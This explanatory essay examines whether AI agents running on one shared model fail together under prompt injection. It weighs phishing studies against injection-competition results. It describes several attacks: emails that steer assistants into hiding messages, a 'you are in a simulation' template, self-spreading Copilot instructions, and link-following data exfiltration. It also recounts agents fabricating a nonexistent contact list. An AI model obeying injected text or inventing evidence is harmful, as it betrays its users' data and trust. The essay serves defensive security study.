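# When every copy of an AI agent has the same weakness

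## The argument that copies are easier to attack than people

An AI agent is a language model that acts for a user through tools such as an email account or a code shell. Most organisations rent a model from a developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google instead of training their own, so agents in thousands of unrelated workplaces may run on the same few models. Security researchers call such a population a monoculture because its members share a design and therefore its weaknesses. The worry is that a hidden instruction that hijacks one agent will also hijack the others, while a human workforce has some protection because people judge differently.

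Suppose an attacker sends the same deceptive message to 1,000 employees at each of two companies. At the first, employees answer their own email. At the second, each employee has an AI assistant that answers it for them, and every assistant runs on the same model. The argument concerns how many inboxes the attacker ends up controlling at each company, and how well the result in one inbox predicts the result in another.

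### How an email can take over an assistant

Software cuts all text into word fragments, called tokens, before a language model receives it, and the model works on a single sequence of these tokens. When an employee asks the assistant to deal with the morning's mail, a surrounding program builds the sequence from the company's standing instructions, then the employee's request, then the text of the emails, with markers showing where each part begins. The model continues the sequence one token at a time. If the continuation has the form of a tool request, such as a request to send a message to a particular address, the program carries it out, adds the result to the sequence and runs the model again. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call this program the harness, and the software that supplies tools and memory the scaffold.

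Language models receive trusted commands and untrusted input through the same channel, as the security researchers Schneier and Raghavan pointed out in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* in January 2026. A sentence in an email can therefore work as an instruction. An ordinary mail program displays the words "delete everything" without acting on them, because its commands arrive by another route.

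The markers help less than one might expect. Simon Willison, a programmer who follows these attacks on his blog, described experiments by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell on how models tell privileged text from a user's text. Style mattered a great deal. When a user's message imitated the way a model writes its internal reasoning, some models, including the open model gpt-oss-20b, complied with requests they were trained to refuse.

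Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the text is in material the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. Schneier and Raghavan also use the term for a user coaxing forbidden answers out of a chatbot, but the indirect kind matters most for the email assistants because anyone who knows the address can send it. They call the problem unsolvable, but also say nobody knows whether an immune model is possible. The second claim is weaker and probably safer. Models have become harder to hijack. In June 2026 Willison reported on a public challenge in which about 6,000 attempts by email failed to extract a secret from one assistant, though he warned that a more sophisticated attacker might still succeed.

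### What copies share

A copy here means one running agent built on a given model. All copies of a model use the same weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how probable each next token is after any sequence of tokens. Two copies that receive the same sequence therefore compute essentially the same probabilities. If a certain phrasing in that sequence makes a harmful tool request likely from one copy, it makes the request about equally likely from the other.

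In practice, copies seldom receive the same input. The assistant in the accounts department has different standing instructions from the one in legal, different notes in memory and different mail around the attacker's message. One user may have asked for a summary and the other for replies. These differences can change whether the model follows the injected instruction. Tools and permissions also limit the damage. An assistant that cannot send mail outside the company may leak nothing even if it follows the instruction exactly.

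Random sampling can also make copies behave differently. Harnesses commonly have the model draw each token at random according to the probabilities it computes, so one copy may comply with an injection while another refuses it, even on identical input. Identical copies still have the same probability of complying with a given input. An injection that succeeds three times in ten would therefore catch roughly 300 of 1,000 identical assistants, and the attacker can always try again.

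### The argument in steps

With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. People differ in judgment, so one trick catches only some of them.
2. Copies of one model share their weaknesses, so they fail alike.
3. An attacker can practise on the same model beforehand, unseen by the intended victims.
4. Therefore one working injection threatens every deployment of that model.

The premise about people holds only if different people fall for different things. General wariness, which Schneier and Raghavan trace to instinct, social norms and workplace procedure, is not enough. If the same forged invoice fools the busy 40% of every office, human variety protects those offices less than the premise implies.

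Attackers can exploit the shared weakness because they can practice first. An attacker opens an ordinary account with the developer, sets up an imitation assistant with an invented inbox, and rewrites the message until it works. The target company sees none of the failed attempts. But an attacker who wants to test a lie on the 1,000 employees has to send it to some of them, and one of those may warn the rest.

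The argument from copying concerns how failures cluster, so it could hold even if every assistant were harder to fool than the typical employee. It is separate from Schneier and Raghavan's claim that present models are "far more gullible than people", which compares the average assistant with the average employee. A company can address gullibility by buying a better model, but if all 1,000 assistants use that model, their failures will still cluster.

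The word "threatens" in the conclusion is also important, because an injection that works on one copy may not work on all of them. If the copies were alike in every respect that matters, an injection that worked in the attacker's imitation inbox would also work in all 1,000 real ones. But their instructions, memory and surrounding text differ, so it would work in fewer, and we can only find out how many by measuring.

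People who accept the argument usually propose giving agents the variety that employees are supposed to have already. The company could run 500 assistants on one developer's model and 500 on another's. Or it could keep one model and randomly vary each copy or request in ways the attacker does not know, for instance by changing the wording of the standing instructions. Reid and colleagues recommend using a range of models and prompts wherever several agents vote on an answer. Either kind of variety helps against injection only to the extent that a message that works on one variant fails on the others.

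### Shared weakness, infection and faulty software

A report that "all the assistants were compromised" could describe three different events, and using a variety of models would not help equally in each.

| | What happens among the 1,000 assistants | Must the assistants be in contact? | Where the repair goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weakness | The attacker's email reaches all of them, and many follow it separately | No | The model, its instructions or the mix of models |
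| Infection | One assistant follows the email and passes the instructions on to others | Yes | The links between agents, as well as the model |
| Fault in shared software | The program around the model allows something it should block | No | The program |

Willison described a clear case of infection in July 2026. Håkon Måløy had found that hidden instructions in a source document could make Microsoft's Copilot for Word alter the document it was drafting and copy the instructions into it. The new document then carried the attack into later work, even without the original. Microsoft had 144 days to prepare a fix, but at publication no mitigation covered the whole class of attack.

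A shared weakness makes infection easier because every recipient is likely to be susceptible, but errors can also spread between different models. Reid and colleagues describe an episode from mid-2025 in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. OpenAI's o3 model referred to a contact list of 93 people that did not exist. When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was asked to look up the list, it created an empty file with a suitable name, and every agent that found the file treated it as proof that the list was real. Four agents spent four days searching for the list. No attacker was involved, but an injected instruction could also spread through a shared folder.

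Faults in the surrounding program are harder to separate, because an attack often combines one with a weakness of the model. Anthropic's Claude chat assistant has a tool for opening web pages. The tool was supposed to open only addresses that the user had typed or that a search had returned, so that an attacker couldn't smuggle private data out inside a web address. Ayush Paul noticed that it would also follow links on pages it had already opened. He built a site with a branching set of links, one for each letter, and instructions that led Claude to spell out its user's name by clicking through them. He also obtained the user's home city and employer. The model followed hostile instructions, so this was an injection, but the data got out because the tool could follow those links. Anthropic fixed this by withdrawing the tool's permission to follow them. Another company's model using the same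 tool would have had the same route available.

### From Windows to language models

The term monoculture comes from farming, and writers on computer security often cite the Irish potato famine of 1845–9, when a single rot destroyed a crop of one variety. The term's best-known use in computing is in *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, September 2003), which warned that the dominance of Microsoft's products put security at risk. If nearly every computer runs the same operating system, one flaw exposes nearly all of them. Daniel Geer lost his job as chief technology officer of the consulting company @Stake after the report came out, according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006).

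Bruce Schneier, a co-author of the 2003 report, qualified its argument in *Software Monoculture* (2010). He observed that computers with the same operating system still differ in their firewalls, updates and settings. The Storm worm reached between 1 and 10 million machines out of more than a billion it could have infected. He added that diversity requires money and expertise, and that two varieties are "little better than one" when a South American potato field may contain hundreds. All three points have counterparts among AI agents. Agents can differ in their instructions and permissions, much as computers differ in their firewalls, and a fleet running two models has two varieties.

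By then the US Air Force had faced this choice in practice and decided to put virtually the same software on all its new desktop computers. Fred Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, reported on a workshop that he and Ken Birman held about the plan. Whether uniformity helps depends on the kind of attack. It helps against attacks that exploit mistakes in how an administrator set a machine up, because experts can get one configuration right and lock it. It amplifies attacks that exploit errors in the product itself. Birman and Schneider advised the Air Force to go ahead and then add artificial diversity, which means automatic random changes that leave a program's function intact but upset an attack that depends on its internal details. Windows Vista already did this by shuffling locations in memory. The protection was probabilistic,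 and it often made an attack crash the program instead of breaking in. Much the same trade-off applies to the 1,000 assistants. Giving them all one carefully written set of permissions prevents many setup mistakes, but a weakness in the weights is an error in the product that they all share.

In *Class Breaks* (2017), Schneier described a class break as a vulnerability that opens a whole class of systems at once. A burglar has to pick mechanical locks one at a time, and success with one does not guarantee success with the next. But someone who finds a design flaw in a hotel's electronic locks can make a card that opens every door, then publish the method for people with no skill to use. Schneier compared the change to the difference between burglaries, which strike a few houses a year, and floods, which strike the whole neighbourhood or nobody. He also noted that attackers, unlike floods,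 study the defences and adapt to them.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, then showed that uniformity can do harm with no attacker and no shock. (This is Manish Raghavan; Schneier's co-author is Barath Raghavan.) In their model two firms hire one candidate each, in random order, and each takes the best person left on its ranking. A firm may use its own evaluator or a shared algorithm. If both use the algorithm, whoever hires later gets the runner-up on a ranking that has already had its say. Let σ be the earlier firm's ranking and π an independent ranking of equal accuracy, with subscripts for the value of the candidates placed first and second. By using π, the later firm gains on average

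E[(π₁ − π₂) · 1(π₁ ≠ σ₁)],

which is the gap between its own top two choices, counted only when the firms favour different people. In several natural models of noisy ranking the gain is positive. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions on the rankings, there is always some algorithm more accurate than the human evaluators which each firm does best to adopt whatever its rival does, although both would hire better people if neither adopted it.

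That result gives independence a value of its own, but hiring is an imperfect guide to security. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that the most common complaint about shared hiring algorithms, that they shut more people out, is mistaken, because when the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of candidates go without a job whether employers use one algorithm or many. This defence of monoculture does not carry over to the email assistants, where the number of inboxes an attacker can take over is not fixed in advance.

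The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, applied the idea directly to language-model agents. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) described "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on the same or similar models fail together on the same input, including a single adversarial prompt. They called using one base model throughout a system the status quo, since variety takes more resources and is less convenient than standardising. In their example, a bank detects fraud with five specialised agents, all variants of one model. Fraudsters find wording that the model misreads, all five agents miss the fraud, and the system reports high confidence because they agree.

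Those five agents are supposed to check one another, so a shared weakness costs them redundancy. The 1,000 email assistants each handle a separate inbox without checking one another, so the harm there is in how many are exposed. The evidence was thin in both cases. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* (2026), by Alberto Chierici, Alistair Reid and Simon O'Callaghan, acknowledged that monoculture collapse had been largely a theoretical concern in mid-2025. The main study it cited as confirmation since then measured how often models give the same wrong answer on a benchmark. An injection has to make an assistant take the particular action the attacker chose, in an inbox the attacker has never seen, which is more specific than causing a mistake.

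## How much human judgment varies

The argument's first premise depends on how much people's judgment differs. Schneier and Raghavan explain at length why people resist tricks, but say little about these differences. In their main example, a drive-through customer orders a cheeseburger, then tells the worker to ignore previous instructions and hand over the money in the cash drawer. Any worker would refuse, so the example shows that people are hard to fool with this request, but gives no evidence that their judgment varies.

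### Shared defences and personal ones

Besides instinct, social learning and workplace procedure, Schneier and Raghavan credit people with a habit of pausing when something feels wrong.

Instinct gives people a sense of what is normal and makes them careful about actions they cannot undo. Schneier and Raghavan attribute it to our being a social species, so it should be much the same in everyone, including where it fails. Social learning varies more, because colleagues pick up the same norms about whom to trust but each also remembers who has helped or cheated them. An accountant who once paid a forged invoice will probably read later invoices more closely than a colleague who has not. Procedures, such as approvals and rules for referring a request upward, are uniform on purpose. If a company requires two signatures for a large payment, a trick that gets round the rule in one branch will probably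 work in the others.

Schneier and Raghavan call the pause an "interruption reflex". Nearly everyone can stop and think again, but what feels wrong to a person depends on what they know, and they may miss it when tired or hurried. Personal experience and a person's state when the message arrives are therefore the most likely sources of variation. The other defences mostly make people harder to fool without making their judgment more varied.

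It can also be useful that people tend to fail in the same ways, because institutions can build checks around common mistakes. Schneier and Sanders (2025) point out in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* that institutions have long done this. Hospital staff count surgical instruments so that none stays inside the patient, and casinos rotate dealers because people make mistakes when they do one task for too long.

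### What employees click on

The best measurements of how much human judgment varies come from phishing. A phishing email poses as a message from someone trustworthy to trick the recipient into following a link, opening a file or giving up a password. Many employers send harmless imitations to their own staff and record who clicks. Researchers call the story in such a message the lure.

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed eight monthly rounds of these tests on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health in 2023. The organisation used ten lures and randomly assigned staff to different sequences of them, with or without training after a click. Recipients clicked on about 13% of the messages overall, but the rate varied widely between lures. A message saying that the IT team had suspended the recipient's Outlook account caught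 1.8% of recipients, a shared Microsoft document 9.0% and a traffic ticket 18.6%. A message about vacation policy caught 30.8%, while one on a similar subject, enrolling in staff benefits, caught only 7.6%.

Over the eight months, 56% of staff clicked at least once, 25.9% at least twice and 3.5% at least four times, and one person clicked every time. Hundreds of people who had avoided seven lures clicked on the eighth.

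An earlier and longer ETH Zurich study, *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), followed 14,733 employees of a large logistics, finance, transport and IT company for 15 months from July 2019. The company sent each employee eight simulated phishing emails at random intervals. Employees clicked on 5.67% of the emails; 32.10% of employees clicked at least once, and 9.8% (1,448 people) clicked on two or more. About 73% of clicks led to a dangerous step, such as entering a password on a fake site, so click rates somewhat overstate the damage.

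Warnings explain part of the gap between the two studies. Two-thirds of the participants in the ETH Zurich study saw a warning above each fake message, and they clicked on about 3.5% of messages. Those who saw no warning clicked on about 10%, which is closer to the San Diego figure. Like a procedure, the warning helped people without relying on differences between them. Training was much less effective. San Diego employees who received training after a click had a failure rate only 1.7 percentage points lower than those who did not, and in the ETH Zurich study the trained group clicked more often than the untrained one.

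Rates elsewhere vary widely. Sommestad and Karlzén, in *A meta-analysis of field experiments on phishing susceptibility*, found a mean of 21% across 48 papers. *Different Seas Different Phishes* (2025), which covers more than 68,000 emails at 36 organisations, found significant differences between economic sectors. Within one company, Lain and colleagues found that the youngest staff, aged 18 and 19, clicked most. Branch workers who used a computer daily, but mainly for one specialised program, clicked more than both office workers and people who rarely used a computer. An attacker who emails only branch workers may therefore face less varied judgment than one who emails the whole company.

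### Separating people from lures

Suppose we write the log-odds that person *i* clicks on lure *j* as

μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + cᵢⱼ.

Here μ is a baseline, aᵢ is how easy person *i* is to fool in general, bⱼ is how persuasive lure *j* is in general, and cᵢⱼ is how well that lure suits that person in particular. The premise is strongest if cᵢⱼ is large, because then different people fall for different lures. If bⱼ is large, a good lure fools many people at once.

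The spread from 1.8% to 30.8% is direct evidence that the lure itself made a difference. Each lure went to thousands of randomly assigned people, so it is very unlikely that the vacation message reached an unusually gullible group by chance.

We can gauge the consequences by asking how much one person's click reveals about another's. Let nⱼ be the number of people who received lure *j* and pⱼ the share who clicked. If we pick a click at random, the chance that another recipient of the same lure also clicked is about

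Σ nⱼpⱼ² / Σ nⱼpⱼ.

In the San Diego data, a message that had caught one person had about an 18% chance of catching another, compared with 13% for a message picked at random. The first figure would also be 13% if all lures were equally good, and 100% if everyone fell for exactly the same messages. Human failures at UC San Diego Health were therefore only weakly correlated. The 13% average understates the risk from a competent attacker, who would drop the weak lures. Someone who sent only the vacation message would catch 31% of recipients.

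It also seems fairly easy to guess which lures will do well. *Insight from a large-scale phishing study* (Connor, 2022) reports tests by the security company F-Secure on 82,402 people at four organisations. The most effective of its four emails was a fake message from human resources that threatened the recipient's annual leave. A similar subject worked best in San Diego. *Spotlight on Phishing* (2021) found that appeals to authority were the most effective psychological technique for getting employees to click. *Not All Victims Are Created Equal* (Canham, Dawkins and Jacobs, 2024), a study at a university, used a scale that rates how hard a phishing message is to detect, and the scores closely matched the click rates. An attacker can therefore choose a strong pretext without knowing much about the individual recipients.

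Repeat clickers are the evidence that some people are easier to fool than others, but some people would click several times by luck even if there were no such difference. For comparison, the last column below shows roughly what the San Diego figures would be if every employee had the same chance of clicking on any given lure, calculated from the published click rates.

| Number of clicks | Actual share of staff | Share if all staff were equally easy to fool |
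|---|---|---|
| At least one | 56% | about 65% |
| At least two | 25.9% | about 24% |
| At least three | 9.8% | about 5% |
| At least four | 3.5% | about 1% |

More people than expected never clicked, and more than expected clicked three or four times, so people did differ in how likely they were to click. These differences can also last. Ho and colleagues cite a study of employees who had failed at least five tests in two years. After intensive training, these employees still failed five further tests at a higher rate than their coworkers.

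Some of the person effect may have little to do with judgment. For example, a nurse who seldom reads email will look careful in these data. In the ETH Zurich study, the warnings explain a good part of the repeat clicking. If everyone in the same warning group had been equally easy to fool, about 8% of participants would still have clicked at least twice, not far below the actual 9.8%.

The size of cᵢⱼ, the fit between person and lure, is harder to establish. Ho and colleagues' statistical model gives each employee a baseline and each lure its own effect, but has no term for the fit between them. Most employees also saw each lure only once, so a click could mean that the lure suited them or that they were distracted. To tell these apart, an experimenter would have to send the same lure again and see whether the same people clicked. One group in San Diego did receive a fake DocuSign request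 in both the second and eighth months, but Ho and colleagues used the repetition only to check that it didn't change their main results.

A single campaign also can't show whether employees differ in judgment or only in luck. If 300 of 1,000 employees click on a message, they may be the 300 who are susceptible to it, or all 1,000 may have had a 30% chance of clicking. In the second case, the employees would be no more varied than identical AI assistants. Some of the 700 who didn't click were probably lucky, although the premise is that they all escaped because their judgment differed.

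### Raising the alarm

Variety can also help if people who recognize a fake message warn the others. Lain and colleagues tested this by adding a button to the company's email program for reporting suspicious messages. Of the 14,733 participants, 4,260 reported at least one. Office workers who used computers frequently reported 22% of the fake messages they received, while the branch workers reported 7.6%. About a tenth of the reports arrived within five minutes of delivery, and 30% to 40% within half an hour.

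Lain and colleagues used these figures to estimate that if a phishing campaign reached 100 people in a company of 1,000, between 8 and 25 of them would report it, and one would very probably do so within five minutes. In the last five months of the study, staff reports also led to the discovery of 252 large, real phishing campaigns comprising 28,830 emails.

A company can benefit in this way even if most of its staff would never notice the trick. It needs a few people who do notice, an easy way for them to report it, and someone who can act on the report before the rest open the message.

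### The restaurant hoaxes

Between 1994 and 2004 an unknown caller telephoned American fast-food restaurants, posed as a police officer and persuaded managers to strip-search employees. Schneier and Raghavan mention the hoaxes as a case where human defences failed. The Kentucky Court of Appeals, in *McDonald's Corporation v. Ogborn* (2009), recorded more than thirty successful hoaxes at McDonald's restaurants alone. All the experts in the case agreed that the calls worked because people have a strong instinct to obey perceived authority. Most people share this weakness, and the caller exploited it for ten years with much the same story.

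The court described in detail one call to a restaurant in Mount Washington, Kentucky, in April 2004. The caller said he was investigating a theft, and an assistant manager followed his instructions to search an eighteen-year-old employee. When the caller asked for a man to watch over the employee, the assistant manager brought in a cook. The cook spoke to the caller, told the assistant manager that the situation was unacceptable and went back to work. The caller then had the assistant manager send for her own fiancé, who obeyed the caller for nearly two hours and sexually assaulted the employee. After the fiancé left, the assistant manager handed the phone to a maintenance man. He and several other employees recognised the fraud, and the call ended. The episode lasted more than three hours.

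Of the four people in this account who dealt with the caller on the manager's side, two obeyed and two did not. QSRweb's *McDonald's opens defense in strip-search trial* (2007) reported that the two who did not, a cook and a maintenance man, later told the jury they knew from common sense that it was wrong to make an employee undress. But the cook's refusal did not protect the employee, because he raised no alarm, and a caller who can keep asking for someone else needs only one person to comply. The maintenance man's doubts did stop the hoax, but only after hours of harm.

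Other calls presumably failed because people's judgment varies. According to the legal blog Overlawyered, which cites no evidence, the caller tried dozens of restaurants until he found someone who believed him. We would need the number of failed calls to compare the hoax with the phishing tests. Thirty successes would be a 75% success rate if he made forty calls, but only 1% if he made 3,000.

McDonald's also had a uniform defence. In a statement published in ABC News' *McDonald's Response*, the company said that the operations manual in every US restaurant forbade staff to search anyone and stated that no legitimate police agency would ask for such a search. It said it had also given managers guidance about hoax calls before 2004. The court, however, held that the evidence supported the conclusion that senior management knew about the hoaxes and deliberately chose not to train or warn restaurant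 staff, and that a proper warning would have prevented further successful hoaxes. A rule in a manual may be too easy to forget when a supposed police officer is on the phone. A specific warning about this caller would have given every restaurant the same protection, whether or not its staff were naturally sceptical.

### A weaker first premise

The evidence supports this version of premise 1:

*People differ in how easy they are to fool, and most deceptive messages catch a minority of those who receive them. But some messages are much better than others, and a good one can catch many people at once, in many different workplaces.*

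People can therefore fail together, as copies can, so the argument depends on how much more strongly the copies' failures are correlated. The San Diego tests offer a rough benchmark. When a lure had caught one employee, the chance that it caught another was about 18% on average, and 31% for the most effective lure. Copies are worse than people in this respect only if an injection that has hijacked one copy succeeds against the next more often than that.

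## How often one attack works again

The second premise is that copies of one model share their weaknesses and so fail alike. Developers sometimes put it more strongly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on the company's tests of the models before release, describes an email with hidden instructions that goes to a thousand inboxes and "compromises every agent that summarizes it". Taken literally, this means that an attack that works once will work every time. Researchers have tested this by repeating successful attacks in the same conversation, in other tasks and on other models.

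### Chance and circumstance

If an injection hijacks 300 of the 1,000 email assistants, it may have worked on those 300 by chance, or they may have been more susceptible than the rest. Suppose every assistant has a 30% chance of following injection A each time it reads the email, while injection B always works on the 300 assistants whose users asked for draft replies and never on the 700 whose users asked for summaries.

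Both injections do the same damage on the first morning. If the attacker sends both emails again the next day, injection A compromises about 210 of the 700 assistants it failed to compromise the first time, while injection B compromises no additional assistants unless users change their requests.

Whether a real attack works again depends on both chance and circumstances. The chance comes from random sampling. The circumstances include the standing instructions, the tools, the surrounding text, and settings that leave the weights unchanged. For example, many models have a mode called thinking, in which they write out their reasoning before they act. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models, ran its automated attacker, Shade, against Claude Opus 5 in tasks where the model operates a computer through the screen. With the same weights in both tests, Shade succeeded in 5 of 2,800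 attempts with thinking on and in 100 of 2,800 with thinking off, according to Anthropic.

To keep chance and circumstance apart, call a copy together with its particular instructions, tools and surrounding text a deployment. Let p(a,d) be the probability that attack *a* hijacks deployment *d* on a single run, let m(a) be the average of p(a,d) over all deployments, and let *b* be the average over all attacks and deployments. If we pick a successful run at random, the chance that the same attack works again is

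- E[p(a,d)²] / b on the same deployment,
- E[m(a)²] / b on another deployment of the same model.

The chance that an attack works on another deployment comes from the same formula that gave 18% for the San Diego phishing emails, where employees took the place of deployments. An average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so an attack is at least as likely to work again on the same deployment as on another one. Injections A and B both have a 30% chance of working on another deployment, but on the same deployment A's chance is still 30% while B's is 100%.

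Premise 2 is about whether an attack works again on other deployments, because the attacker practises on an imitation inbox and then attacks real ones. Most of the published evidence is about repeating an attack on the same deployment.

### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

The largest public test of indirect injection in 2026 was a competition that Gray Swan ran with AI developers and the British and American government institutes for AI security. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reported the results in March. Over three weeks, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, competing for $40,000 in prizes. In 18 of the 41 scenarios, the agent used tools such as email or home controls; in 15 it wrote code, and in 8 it operated a computer through the screen.

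Each scenario began with a conversation that the organisers had written, with one gap for the participant to fill. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent messages, and the participant writes part of a marketing email in the inbox to try to make the assistant mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. An attack usually had to pass two checks. A program checked that the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model checked that the agent's final reply gave no sign of it.

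Participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3.2% of attempts. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios of the two main rounds, but Opus 4.5 in only 13. (Four scenarios belonged to a pilot round, which these rates leave out.)

These rates include every failed draft, so they measure how hard it was to find a working attack, not how likely a finished attack is to work. The conditions also favoured the attackers. Participants saw the whole conversation before they wrote and knew exactly which action they had to cause, and Dziemian and colleagues asked some developers to switch off the filters they normally put around their models. The researchers therefore treat the results as an upper limit on the agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks. A real attacker could adapt over several turns, which the competition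 did not allow.

Effort was also uneven. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, and all participants could choose which models and scenarios to attack. This is a limited concern for the ranking of the models, since most models had between 130 and 160 attackers and those with more attackers did not have higher rates.

### Running a successful attack again

Dziemian and colleagues then sampled up to nine successful attacks for each pairing of model and scenario, 2,679 in all, and ran each one once on every model that could process it, including the model it had originally broken. On the Claude and GPT models, at least 50% of the attacks worked again. Attacks worked again at similar rates on weaker models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, Amazon's Nova 1 Premier and Alibaba's Qwen3 VL.

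The same text, in the same conversation, with the same weights, often failed the second time, so the premise is not literally true. But the 50% repeat success rate is far above the 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts that originally succeeded, so an attack that has worked once is much more likely to succeed than a typical attempt.

Some of the failures occur because the competition selected attacks that had worked once, including some that worked by luck. Suppose participants write 1,000 texts that each have a 5% chance of success. About 50 work and enter the sample, and only two or three of those work again. A rerun success rate of 50% could mean that every attack in the sample works half the time, or that the sample mixes dependable attacks with lucky ones. In the first case, each attack would succeed against about 500 of 1,000 assistants in identical circumstances. In the second, a dependable attack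 would succeed against nearly all of them and a lucky one against very few. A single rerun of each attack cannot distinguish these cases, and Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that several runs would have been better.

The check on the agent's final reply probably lowers the rerun rate too. During the competition, only about 24% of the attacks that made Opus 4.5 take the harmful action also passed that check, compared with about 53% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On a rerun, an agent may therefore have forwarded the private file again but mentioned it to the user, and the attack would count as a failure even though the file had leaked. The harmful action itself could have recurred in well over 50% of reruns.

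### From one model to another

The same reruns show how often an attack that broke one model breaks a different one. The results are very lopsided.

| Attacks that had broken | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (44 attacks) | at least 50% (rerun) | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (150 attacks) | at least 12% | 12–69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 (454 attacks) | 1–5% | above 10% on every model |
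| Qwen3 VL (276 attacks) | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on weaker models |

Attacks that broke the most robust model worked on most of the others about as often as a typical attack worked when repeated on the model it first broke. Attacks that broke a weak model almost never worked on the strongest ones. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack that gets past strong safety training must exploit something more basic in how models follow instructions.

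Knowing which model the victim runs helped the attacker a lot against Opus 4.5. Only 2.5% of the 2,679 attacks (about 67) worked on it. At least 22 of those were among the 44 that had broken it before, so attacks that had originally broken other models worked less than 2% of the time. On Qwen3 VL, 53% of all the attacks worked, and most of those had originally broken some other model. Sharing weights therefore matters most when the model is strong. The same email will often work on two assistants that share a weak model, but it will also often work on assistants running many other models.

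Part of the contrast comes from which tasks the attacks target. All 44 attacks on Opus 4.5 come from the minority of tasks in which anyone broke it, and those tasks may be easier to attack on any model.

The figure of 44–81% also rests on only 44 attacks, each run once, so chance alone could move a result by about 15 percentage points in either direction. The attacks are not independent either, because several may come from the same person or scenario. Participants could also see what worked on one model and adapt it for another. If someone developed an attack on weak models and kept improving it until it broke Opus 4.5, it would almost inevitably work on weak models too. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the general pattern.

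An earlier and larger competition found the same pattern. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the competition, which ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Almost 2,000 participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios, and more than 60,000 attempts succeeded. Some attacks were indirect, and in others the participant talked to the agent directly. Every model failed at least once in every scenario.

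Zou and colleagues took attacks that had broken one model and tried them on the others. The attacks generally worked best on the original model. Attacks that had broken robust models transferred well, and weak models were vulnerable to attacks from almost any model. Models from the same developer, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tended to share vulnerabilities. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about the competition, Zou said that 15–50% of attacks transferred to different models. Zou and colleagues concluded that AI systems from different developers risk failing together. The two competitions are not fully independent evidence, because the same company ran both, with overlapping teams and probably some of the same participants, but the models were almost entirely different.

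### From one task to another

An attacker who practises on an invented inbox needs an attack that still works in a different setting. The closest evidence in the Arena study is about templates, attacks that an attacker can reuse by changing a sentence or a few words.

Dziemian and colleagues searched for attack templates that worked in several scenarios. They converted each successful attack into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then linked attacks whose numbers were very similar. They found five groups that each covered at least three scenarios. The largest contained 63 successful attacks, in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on 9 models. Its template told the agent that it was inside a simulation and presented the attacker's text as the control panel. The other four groups each covered between three and eight scenarios.

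One participant wrote all 63 attacks, which shows how widely one person can apply a single idea and makes it unlikely that the result comes from many people copying a popular trick. But the search covered only successful attacks, so it doesn't show how often the template failed, and the template may not have worked reliably anywhere. It belongs to a wider strategy of presenting the task as a simulation, game or story, which succeeded in 3.7% of attempts, compared with 3.2% for all attempts.

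The 2025 competition gives a better measure, because Zou and colleagues counted how many scenarios one attack template could break when they changed only the harmful request. It worked in 58% of the scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash, 50% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, 45% on Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 33% on both Cohere's Command-R and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The template was one of the best of 60,000 successful attacks, and these models are old and were fairly easy to attack, but it still failed in at least 42% of the scenarios on each model.

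Automated attackers also seem to find reusable forms. Lambda, a cloud company that sells AI services, held a competition with the University of California, Berkeley, in which AI agents attacked other agents in 21 scenarios. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* reported that a substantial group of the 1,433 winning attacks had similar rhetorical forms across unrelated subjects. The finding is about the form of the attacks, so it doesn't show how often any one of them would work elsewhere.

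None of these results quite matches the situation in premise 2. A template changes between tasks because the attacker wants something different each time, such as a file in one scenario and a purchase in another. The attacker with 1,000 inboxes wants the same thing from each and sends the same text, which should make the attack easier to repeat. But competitors could see the conversation they were attacking, and this attacker usually can't.

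### Newer models

Every model in the Arena study now has a successor, and the newest ones are much harder to hijack. Gray Swan has continued the competitions, and in September 2026 Anthropic reported results on a benchmark drawn from the rounds held in the first half of that year. Gray Swan chose the benchmark's 1,804 attacks, which cover 37 scenarios, because they transferred well between models. Claude Fable 5.1 followed the attacker's instructions in 0.1% of single attempts, and attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. With the same number of attempts, they succeeded 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most others. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the replacement of Fable 5.1 on 9 November.

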